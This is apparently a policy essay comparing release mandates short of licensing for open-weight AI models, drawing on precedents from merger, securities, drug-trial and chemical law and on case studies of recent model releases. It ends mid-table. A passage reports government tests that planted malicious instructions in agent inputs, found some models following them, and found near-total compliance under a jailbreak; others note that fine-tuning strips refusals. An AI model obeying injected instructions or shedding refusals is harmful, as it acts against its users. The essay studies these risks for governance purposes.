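# Release mandates short of licensing for open-weight AI models

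## What is an intermediate release mandate, and how does it differ from a licence?

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. In a hosted release, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it text or images through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training on a very large number of examples, that determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

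An intermediate release mandate imposes a binding duty that a developer must meet before publishing a model's weights, but leaves the final decision to the developer unless an authority acts to stop the release. It is stricter than leaving the choice entirely to the developer and less strict than a licence, which makes publication unlawful until an authority approves it. Five such duties recur in the debate: self-certification, a waiting period, staged release, third-party evaluation and a government review window.

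Hosted and open-weight release are regions on a longer scale. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use (Google DeepMind's Flamingo), through API access (OpenAI's GPT-4) and published weights (Meta's Llama 2), to weights with data and code (EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX). Most "open" models do not reach that last step. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because anyone can alter these models, but nobody can rebuild them from scratch without the training data and code.

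### Why publication changes the problem

The first difference is that nobody can take weights back once they are released. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can remove a file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point from which anyone could withdraw it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report for President Biden by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, mentions this case.

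The developer also cannot monitor how people use copies of the model on other machines. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can identify users, limit their requests and cut them off, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. The hardware that large models need is a partial check. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 in total. Many users will rent instead of buying, and the companies that host models for them know which models they run and could help with monitoring. But small models don't need such hardware. An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, runs on a personal computer.

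Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can remove that behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. This takes far less money and skill than building a model. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can also do it by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Hosted models can fail too, because users trick them into forbidden answers and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But the developer of a hosted model can respond once it learns of a failure, by filtering requests, retraining the model or closing accounts. After the weights are published, the law can still punish people who misuse the model, but it can do little about the model itself.

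Openness has considerable benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model in-house without sending records to anyone, and the version it has tested will not change without warning. Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and to be sure they can repeat an experiment, since the developer of a hosted model can retire it. Smaller firms can build on models they could not afford to train, and decide for themselves what those models should and should not do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of the Llama 2 series at around $6 million. The paper also notes that much research needs the training data as well, and that publishing weights does little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

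### The default rule

A licence and an intermediate release mandate differ in what happens if the authority has not answered by the deadline. Under a licence, release remains unlawful, whereas under an intermediate mandate it may go ahead, even if both laws require the same tests, documents and two-month wait. This default rule is a better way to classify proposals than their names. A "review" that an agency may extend indefinitely is a licence, while a so-called "licence" that takes effect automatically after sixty days without an answer is a review window. Some proposals don't settle the question. Özcan and colleagues would have developers open a model only on credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and whether that amounts to a licence depends on who judges the evidence and what the developer may do in the meantime.

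Self-certification places the least burden on anyone other than the developer. Before publishing the model, the developer signs a statement that it has met a named standard, such as having run an adversarial fine-tuning test. This test trains the model further, as a hostile user might, to estimate what harm the released weights could do. Release is lawful once the developer signs, without any authority having to act. If the statement was false, the developer faces a penalty afterwards.

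A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between two events, here usually the hosted release and the publication of the weights. The developer must launch the hosted version first and may publish the weights once the period ends. This gives outsiders time to examine the model if they choose, but in its basic form it gives nobody a new power to object.

Staged release also takes time, but each step depends on what the previous one showed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual order, in which the developer first gives trusted partners or the public access through an API, looks for dangerous features, perhaps trains the model further, and publishes the weights only if confident that the systemic risk is minimal. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends much the same.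 Both are voluntary guidance. A mandate would make the steps compulsory and require the developer to record, before each one, why the last one justified it. If the authority says nothing, the developer can proceed once it judges the condition for the next step met. If the law instead required an agency to approve every step, each approval would be a licence.

Under a third-party evaluation mandate, the developer must give the model to an independent tester, public or private, which must report before the developer releases the weights. The developer may then release them whatever the report finds, although a bad report in a regulator's hands makes that an uncomfortable decision. The statute would need to set a date after which the developer may release the weights even if the report is unfinished. Otherwise the tester could block release by delaying its report, and the mandate would no longer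 be intermediate.

The review window is the intermediate mandate closest to a licence. The developer gives a government agency access to the model a set number of days before release, and the agency must finish its tests and raise any objection within that time. If it raises none by then, the release goes ahead. Whether an objection can stop the release depends on the agency's other powers.

An imaginary case shows the differences. A company launches a hosted model on 1 March and wants to publish the weights the same day. On 10 April, a security firm using the hosted version discovers that the model can break into a common type of internet router without human help. The lengths of time in the table are invented.

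| Rule | When the weights may go out | If no authority acts | What the discovery of 10 April changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 1 March | The company decides | Nothing; copies are in circulation |
| Self-certification | 1 March, on signature | Release is lawful | The company may face a penalty, if it certified a test it never ran |
| Review window of 30 days | 31 March | Release is lawful | Nothing, unless the agency found the flaw itself in March |
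| Third-party evaluation, report due in 45 days | 15 April | Release is lawful once the report is in | The tester can include it; the company may still publish |
| Waiting period of 90 days | 30 May | Release is lawful | The company and the router makers have 50 days for repairs |
| Staged release | No fixed date | The company proceeds when it judges the condition met | The company must hold the weights until it can justify the next step |
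| Licence, decision due in 60 days | On approval, whenever that comes | Release stays unlawful | The agency has grounds to refuse |

The review window involves the state more than any other intermediate measure, but in this case it allows the weights to be released ten days before anyone finds the flaw. The waiting period hardly involves the state and leaves time to fix the flaw. If someone had found the flaw on 20 March, the review window would have worked better. So the five measures can't be neatly ranked by strictness, and how well they work depends heavily on how long it takes to discover dangerous capabilities.

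A review window and a licence require the same work from the agency, but if the agency doesn't act, a release can go ahead under a review window and not under a licence. This default matters in practice because agencies may be unable to keep up. NTIA judged in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from open-weight models. An agency in that position would hold up harmless releases under a licence because it lacked staff, and would let dangerous ones through under a review window.

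### What the US government considered in 2024

That judgement comes from the fullest official treatment of the options. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for a study of models with widely available weights. NTIA invited comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July. (President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.)

NTIA's chapter on restrictions, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists several options: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licensing of the firms that receive weights, limits on hosted access, and two that bear directly on intermediate mandates. The first is a mandated staged release, in which access widens as the developer evaluates risks and effects after deployment. NTIA cited a comment by Anthony Barrett, who wanted restricted access first and release of the weights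 only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. The second would require an agency to review and approve "model licenses" before the weights are released. The term is ambiguous, since a model licence is ordinarily the set of terms on which a developer lets others use its model. But this option still belongs with licensing rather than review windows, because the weights could not be released without the agency's approval.

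NTIA noted that restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and deny rival states models to build on. It weighed these benefits against the loss of transparency and safety research, the chance that talent and investment would move abroad, and a possible conflict with the First Amendment. The risks would also persist if other countries with capable developers did not adopt similar restrictions. NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks, but it assessed restrictions as a group and never considered mandated staged release separately from a ban. Its conclusion is therefore weak evidence about the milder options taken alone.

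NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. The evaluation would include measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. NTIA listed pre-release licensing and a hosted-only rule as possible later actions, which "should require significant evidence of risk". It also recommended that the government set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, with results made public where possible. This testing would be an intermediate mandate if it were compulsory.

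NTIA also admitted that, under its own plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the models in question were released. This seems to me a hard problem, and it is the best argument for measures that produce evidence before release. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) had already urged "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk, in place of wholesale restrictions. The group, whose members came from AI companies, universities and civil society, also wanted a strong bias towards openness and warned that staged access could be slow and hold back useful work.

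### Marginal risk

The "risk" in "in proportion to the risk" usually means marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Bommasani and colleagues centred their 2023 policy brief on this idea. They also argued that licensing, and liability for whatever users later do with a model, would fall hardest on open developers while doing little to reduce risk. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues published a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, establishes how much of the risk exists without open models, lists the present defences, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

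They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two cases themselves. They found low marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, where plausible defences looked difficult. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, so it does not automatically apply to later models.

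NTIA adopted the idea in a stricter form. It counted a risk only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies (including smaller models), and from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the related "boiling frog" objection that a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their procedure does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

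The strength of a mandate can depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds relative to some baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing and outside audit for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier, prescribes standard evaluations for those level with it, and applies lighter measures to models well below it. The choice of baseline determines which developers the law covers. Almost any capable open-weight release adds some risk compared with a hosted release of the same model. If the baseline is instead the open-weight models already available, only the first model to reach a new capability adds much risk, and developers who follow would be exempt. Exempting them is reasonable insofar as delaying their releases would protect nobody, but a series of small increases could add up to a large risk unless the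 law also sets an absolute limit.

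## What have open-weight developers tested and delayed of their own accord?

Developers of open-weight models have so far mostly decided for themselves what to test and when to publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that no shared standard guides the decision. The effect of an intermediate mandate therefore depends on what developers already do without one. The table lists five prominent releases from 2024 to late 2026. The gap is the number of days between the hosted release and the publication of the weights.

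| Model and developer | Hosted release | Weights | Gap in days | Tests the developer had published by then | Outsiders involved before the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Meta | 23 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 0 | Trials of help with hacking and with chemical and biological attacks | No independent report |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 0 | Performance benchmarks | None named |
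| gpt-oss, OpenAI | None before the weights | 5 August 2025 | 0 | Adversarial fine-tuning test | Experts who reviewed the test method |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | Performance benchmarks at the hosted launch | Deployment partners, for engineering |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 | Cybersecurity scores at the preview, refusal rates with the weights | Governments and corporate users |

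Meta and DeepSeek both released their models' weights on the day they announced them, but Meta reported much more safety testing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described trials in which people attempted hacking exercises, or planned fictitious chemical and biological attacks, with and without the model. Meta found that the model gave them no significant advantage. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported the model's performance in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A revised version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, added a safety assessment eight months after the model's release. Outsiders could challenge even Meta's trials only after the weights were in circulation.

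### OpenAI's two postponements

OpenAI promised to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019 by early summer 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model would come later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected and needed a little longer. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas. He gave no new date and pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, about three weeks later than it had planned in July.

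Altman said the first postponement was for research, so there is no reason to count it as caution. The second is the clearest case in the table of a developer holding weights back for safety. OpenAI ran the right test, adversarial fine-tuning, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since the release.

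They are less satisfied with how OpenAI reached its decision. The company judged the results by its own internal framework, with no outside oversight, and against a standard that moves whenever a competitor publishes something better. Outside experts reviewed the test method but had no say over the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already published, did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge. So the most carefully tested release in the table was acceptable partly because other companies had already released comparable models. Özcan and colleagues record that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, published further models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have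 run such tests privately, but nobody outside could check.

OpenAI also offered no hosted version during the postponement, so outsiders had nothing to examine and all the benefit of the delay had to come from OpenAI's own work.

### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The table takes 16 July as the launch date; *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives 17 July, which would shorten the gap between launch and weight release to ten days. Moonshot kept its promise (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*; Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, placed its overall performance just behind the best closed models,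 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fullest explanation of the gap comes from vLLM (2026), a project whose free software runs open-weight models on large servers. The vLLM team proposed the gap and Moonshot agreed to it. In the days around a launch, the developer is still settling its products, documentation, evaluations and safety work. If the weights have to come out at the same time, the people who write the supporting software face a deadline that keeps moving. A fixed gap lets the developer freeze the final version of the model and gives the software team time to test against it. K3 needed that time more than most models because it stores its record of earlier text in an unusual form, so vLLM had to redesign the mechanism that saves a server from processing the same opening text twice.

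In this account, safety work is one of several tasks that keep a developer busy at launch, and publication does not depend on the result. Moonshot may also have run safety tests during the eleven days, but the stated purpose of the gap was engineering, and it would have served that purpose without them.

The wait before releasing the weights had commercial uses too. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown to the hour and offered to email people the moment the weights were public. Daily sales at Moonshot rose at least sixfold after the launch, while the company was seeking investment at a $50 billion valuation ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot to release breakthrough Kimi K3 AI model for download*. Once weights are public, other companies can offer the model on their own servers, so a developer that waits keeps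 that business to itself for a while. But Moonshot was in a poor position to profit from this, since it ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, as Krywko reports. Revenue may have made the wait more attractive, but there is no good evidence that it was the reason for it.

Before the release, a few partners jointly approved by Moonshot and vLLM tested the release candidate on their own systems, and the files did not spread more widely. They checked how the model behaved under load and whether the software recovered from failures. The same arrangement could serve security testers, and it weakens any claim that open-weight developers have no practical way to give selected outsiders early access.

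vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the software was ready for both Nvidia and AMD chips on 27 July. Delaying a release to prepare such software may not always help safety. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, treats access to a model like K3 as beginning when a user has both the weights and whatever else is needed to run them. By that definition, the eleven days of engineering may have let everyone with enough hardware, including attackers, use K3 effectively sooner than if the weights had been published before anyone could run them well. The hosted version did give outsiders eleven days to look for dangerous capabilities, but they would have had little time to act on what they found and no formal way to stop the release. In the week before publication, a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned Nvidia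 chips and copying from competitors' models, but the weights came out on schedule.

The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), appeared on the same day as the weights, so outsiders could not examine the developer's detailed evidence before the release.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's three-week gap is harder to interpret, because safety work and engineering were happening at the same time. The company opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) listed the weights as "coming soon", and the company told the press they would be out on 27 October, then released them on 29 October. Mistral did not usually leave such a gap. The changelog records Mistral Medium 3.5 as an open-weight release on the day it came out in April 2026, and in June 2025 the company released the weights of Mistral Small 3.2 three days before offering the model through its API.

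Mistral did give a safety reason for delaying the weights. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, which uses the model's nickname, reports that Mistral would release them once security tests were complete. Before then, cybersecurity specialists and state authorities were to try a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. That is closer to a staged release than anything Moonshot described. Testers can also learn more about what the weights can do from a version that refuses less than from the public preview.

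But Mistral was also still training the model throughout the three weeks, and credited the extra training with better results in programming, defensive cybersecurity and reasoning, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* describes the trials with governments and corporate users as a way of improving performance. Mistral also offered the model at half price for the first two weeks of the preview. We can't tell from its statements whether it would have published sooner if training had ended sooner, or what security test result would have stopped the release. It had fixed the release date before the tests were over, and the two-day slip is too short to tell us much.

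Because Mistral continued training after the preview, outsiders who examined the preview on 6 October saw a weaker model than the one Mistral published, and the difference lay partly in cybersecurity, where the danger was greatest. Moonshot's gap had a less cautious purpose, but vLLM's plan for a frozen final version would suit outside testers much better. A law that measured the delay from the first hosted preview would count Mistral's full 23 days, although nobody outside the company could have examined the finished model for that long.

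Mistral's published figures also need careful reading. At the preview, Mistral announced that its model had solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. When it released the weights, it reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests across three benchmarks. The two claims are compatible if the model can tell an attacker from a defender, which Mistral says its safeguards are designed to do. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the test values are the company's own. The refusal rate also describes the model as released, before anyone fine-tunes it. Mistral warned that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that customers run, and conceded that the model could make real attacks easier.

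### Government tests after publication

Government testers have often evaluated open-weight models only after release. On 30 September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, which had come out in August.

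In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material handled by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions instead of the user's. In another test, which used a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. People had been able to download R1-0528 for four months by then. CAISI also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its weights were public.

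Neither DeepSeek result would clearly have justified stopping the release. The weakness in agents mainly endangers the people who use the model, and they can read the evaluation and choose another model. The 94% matters less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a determined user can remove the refusals anyway. But CAISI's evaluation came after publication. If DeepSeek had learned of the weakness earlier, it could have retrained the model before releasing it. Afterwards, it could only publish a better version and hope that people switched.

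The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that open weights make such scrutiny easier. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some major open-weight developers offer no consistent legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in the way. The same paper suggests that developers currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage these risks.

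### How much a mandate would change

Moonshot and Mistral would have met a legal requirement to wait ten days between hosted release and releasing weights, but none of the five developers would have met a thirty-day requirement. OpenAI would have failed even the ten-day rule, though it is the only one of the five that publicly postponed its weights for safety alone. The length of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how careful a developer has been, and a waiting period would impose a new requirement on careful and careless companies alike.

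Meta and OpenAI had already done what a duty to publish tests for dangerous uses by release day would require. Mistral had done part of it, publishing scores for hacking ability and refusals but no estimate of what hostile fine-tuning could add. DeepSeek had not done it for R1, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba presented anything comparable to OpenAI's evaluation in the weeks after gpt-oss was released. If the law specified an adversarial fine-tuning test, only OpenAI's release, of the five, would clearly qualify. Requiring third-party evaluation would be the largest change, since no independent tester had published a report before any of these releases. Mistral planned to give state authorities access, but no one has described any power they had to object.

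These five releases show that practice differs between companies and changes from one release to the next within the same company. They are not a fair sample of the industry, because all five are prominent. The list also probably understates how much restraint there has been, since it leaves out models that a company tested and then decided to withhold.

Many large developers have adopted frontier safety policies, which promise particular safeguards if a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability. Zhang observes that the policies' effect in practice is largely untested. He also finds that governments have recognised restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have not established a clear procedure for deciding when to use it. For the most severe misuse risks, existing laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require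 developers to disclose how they manage the danger, and leave the choice of technical measures to them. If a company already publishes serious tests, a mandate would mainly stop it from skipping them when a competitor is about to release first.

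## How do waiting periods for mergers, securities and drugs work?

US law already makes companies wait before they merge, sell shares to the public, test a drug on people or manufacture a new chemical. All four waits originally let the company go ahead if the agency did not object in time, so they are the closest precedents for a waiting period or a review window on model weights. The merger and drug-trial waits still work roughly as written, but companies going public rarely rely on the securities wait, and Congress turned the chemicals wait into a licence in 2016.

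### Mergers

Before 1976, American companies often completed mergers before the competition authorities had time to examine them. The authorities could sue afterwards, but even when they proved a merger unlawful, legal principles often prevented courts from undoing it, and the harm to consumers continued. The Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives this as the reason Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which the Commission enforces with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

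The Act applies to deals above a certain size; the main threshold rose to $126.4 million in 2025. In most cases the buyer and the seller each file a form with data on the deal, their businesses and their industry. The filing doesn't count until the buyer has paid a fee, according to the statutory text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. The companies must then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash directly or the sale is part of a bankruptcy.

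If the agencies do nothing, the companies may complete the deal when the wait ends. Before then, an agency that has doubts can issue a "second request" for more documents and data. The deal is then on hold until both companies have substantially complied, and for up to 30 days after that. Only a federal court can extend the wait further, under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*. The length of the review therefore depends a good deal on how fast the companies comply. The law firm Akin (2026) reports that these reviews have been getting shorter. A company that expects trouble can also give the agency more time by withdrawing its filing and refiling. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* waives the second fee if the company refiles during the first wait and before any second request.

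If the extended wait also ends without agency action, the companies may merge. An agency that still objects has to persuade a judge to stop them. The FTC challenged two medical-device deals in 2025. It won a court order blocking Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve but lost in court over GTCR's purchase of Surmodics. The Act is an intermediate mandate because the agencies can delay a merger on their own authority but need a court to block it.

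Few deals receive a second request. In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1%. Over ten years the share has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. It rises steeply with deal size, and four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion received one. Most other companies only have to file a form, pay a fee and wait a month.

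The statute lets the agencies end even that month-long wait early, at their discretion. They granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early termination in fiscal 2016, none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025. They did not need approval from Congress to stop granting requests or to resume granting some of them later.

Companies that complete a deal or take control before the waiting period ends owe up to $53,088 for each day of violation. In January 2025 the FTC accused the oil companies XCL and Verdun of controlling significant parts of EP Energy's daily operations before their $1.4 billion deal had closed. The three companies settled for $5.6 million, about 0.4% of the price. Dishonest filings can cost far more. In a pending case, the Antitrust Division alleges that the investment firm KKR altered and withheld documents and sometimes failed to file at all, and the maximum penalty exceeds $650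 million.

### Securities

A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, its finances and what it is selling. Section 8(a) of the Securities Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 77h*, makes the statement effective on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC chooses. Sales may then begin. The SEC can object if the statement is incomplete, inaccurate or misleading, but not because it considers the investment a bad one.

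If the SEC can see a fault in the registration statement itself, it can give notice within ten days of filing, hold a hearing and block the statement from taking effect until the company corrects it. If the SEC discovers a falsehood later, even after sales have begun, it can suspend the registration with a stop order.

Formally, this is permission by silence, but amendments can extend the wait. If a company amends its statement before the effective date, the twenty days start again, unless the SEC consented to the amendment or ordered it. SEC staff usually have comments on a new company's statement, and the company answers them by amending. If it amended on day 18, it would have to wait until day 38, and a further amendment would restart the twenty days again.

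Most companies going public therefore give up the twenty-day default, under which a registration takes effect automatically. SEC rules let them include a "delaying amendment", a standard clause that postpones the registration until the SEC declares it effective. Once the staff have no more comments, the company asks the SEC to "accelerate" the registration by declaring it effective on a particular day, often at a particular hour. A company could still insist on the statutory twenty days, but it would then be selling shares under a document that the staff had questioned and could still challenge. An ordinary share offering now works much like a licence application, although Congress never required a licence.

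The SEC can also halt the waiting period without the company's cooperation. OpenJurist's *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, an appeals court judgment, recounts an earlier case, *Jones*, in which a company tried to withdraw its registration statement on the nineteenth day. The SEC refused and called a stop-order hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not force the company to attend, but concluded that notice of the hearing had kept the registration from taking effect, even though the SEC had not yet proved anything.

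Since 2005, large companies with a record of regular public reporting, called "well-known seasoned issuers", have been able to file a registration that takes effect immediately and sell securities under it for years. This exception depends on who is filing and relies on information that is already public. A similar rule for AI could exempt developers from a waiting period if they publish thorough tests of every model. It would suit their routine releases better than their most capable ones, because a developer's good record provides little evidence about a capability that none of its earlier models had.

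### Drugs

US drug law applies both default rules to the same product. Before testing a new drug on people, the company or researcher responsible for the trial must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. Under federal regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold".

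The FDA can put a first trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure written for them is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. The last ground is important because a trial can go ahead if the FDA does not object before the waiting period ends. Without it, a sponsor could benefit from submitting too little information and waiting. For later trials, the FDA can also object to a design that clearly cannot meet the trial's aims.

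A hold reverses the default, so the trial may not start without the FDA's permission. The agency has 30 days to respond once the sponsor has dealt with the problem and replied in full, but the trial must still wait if the agency misses that deadline. Some commenters on the rules wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA answered in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the procedure has to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. The agency can therefore impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later.

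A sponsor that plans to enrol people in a trial under an exception from informed consent needs the FDA's written authorisation first and can't treat silence as permission, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile. A law on model weights could copy this split by letting most releases go ahead unless the regulator objects, while requiring the regulator's explicit approval for a narrow class defined in the statute.

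The FDA continues to supervise a trial after it begins. The sponsor reports serious and unexpected reactions, and the FDA can suspend the trial, or end it and have the sponsor recall unused supplies.

To sell the drug, however, the manufacturer needs the FDA's approval, and it can't get that by waiting. Drug law therefore lets a small, closely monitored trial begin if the FDA doesn't object, but requires a licence for wide distribution. If a hosted preview is like a trial and publishing weights is like selling the drug, this precedent favours a licence for publishing weights, especially since published weights, unlike drugs, can't be recalled. But the FDA also requires proof that a drug works, and few people want a government agency to decide whether a language model is useful enough to publish. The rules for drug trials are a better guide to designing an intermediate mandate than the whole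 system is to choosing between a mandate and a licence.

### New chemicals

In 2016, Congress changed the default rule in the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not grow to match. The Act requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could begin when the period ended if the EPA had not acted. Under that rule, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency ruled on the risks of about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from further review, which allowed those chemicals onto the market.

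Congress ended this in June 2016. Under the present law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604*, a company may begin manufacture only after the EPA reviews its notice and makes a decision. If the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start at once, even before the 90 days are up. If the EPA finds such a risk, or has too little information to judge, it must impose whatever limits or prohibition are needed. It can extend the review for good cause by up to 90 days in total. If it still misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay, but the company still may not start.

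The EPA estimates that the change increased its workload about fivefold, and it has missed most of its deadlines since. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, counted 446 pending cases in January 2026, of which 409 were past 90 days and 307 had been under review for a year or more. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), which appears to use a broader count, put the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January.

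The industry blames the agency for the delays, but a critic from the watchdog group PEER replied in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* that the EPA had only 36 scientists for the work and that companies sometimes sent them little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one study. The EPA's own inspector general also found that the agency had too few staff to meet the deadlines, as Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process* reports. Of the 436 notices pending in July 2025, 145 were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. Applicants often agree to reviews longer than 180 days, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes, and they have little reason to refuse when they need a favourable decision.

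The EPA rarely refuses outright. It closed 2,299 notices between the amendment and July 2025. It allowed 787 of the chemicals without restrictions and 1,016 with them, and companies withdrew 473 notices. It barred only 23 chemicals, some only until the company had done more testing, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders. Some withdrawals were probably refusals in effect, but waiting has still burdened industry much more than refusals have. In a survey by the trade group SOCMA (2026), 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. SOCMA is campaigning to change the law, so that figure may overstate the problem.

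The delay did have some benefit. The EPA put restrictions on 44% of the notices it closed, and under the old law it would have had to identify those chemicals in time or let them through. These totals don't show how many dangerous chemicals the old rule missed.

### Choices for a law on weights

| | Merger | Securities | First human trial | New chemical since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wait | 30 days | 20 days | 30 days | 90 days |
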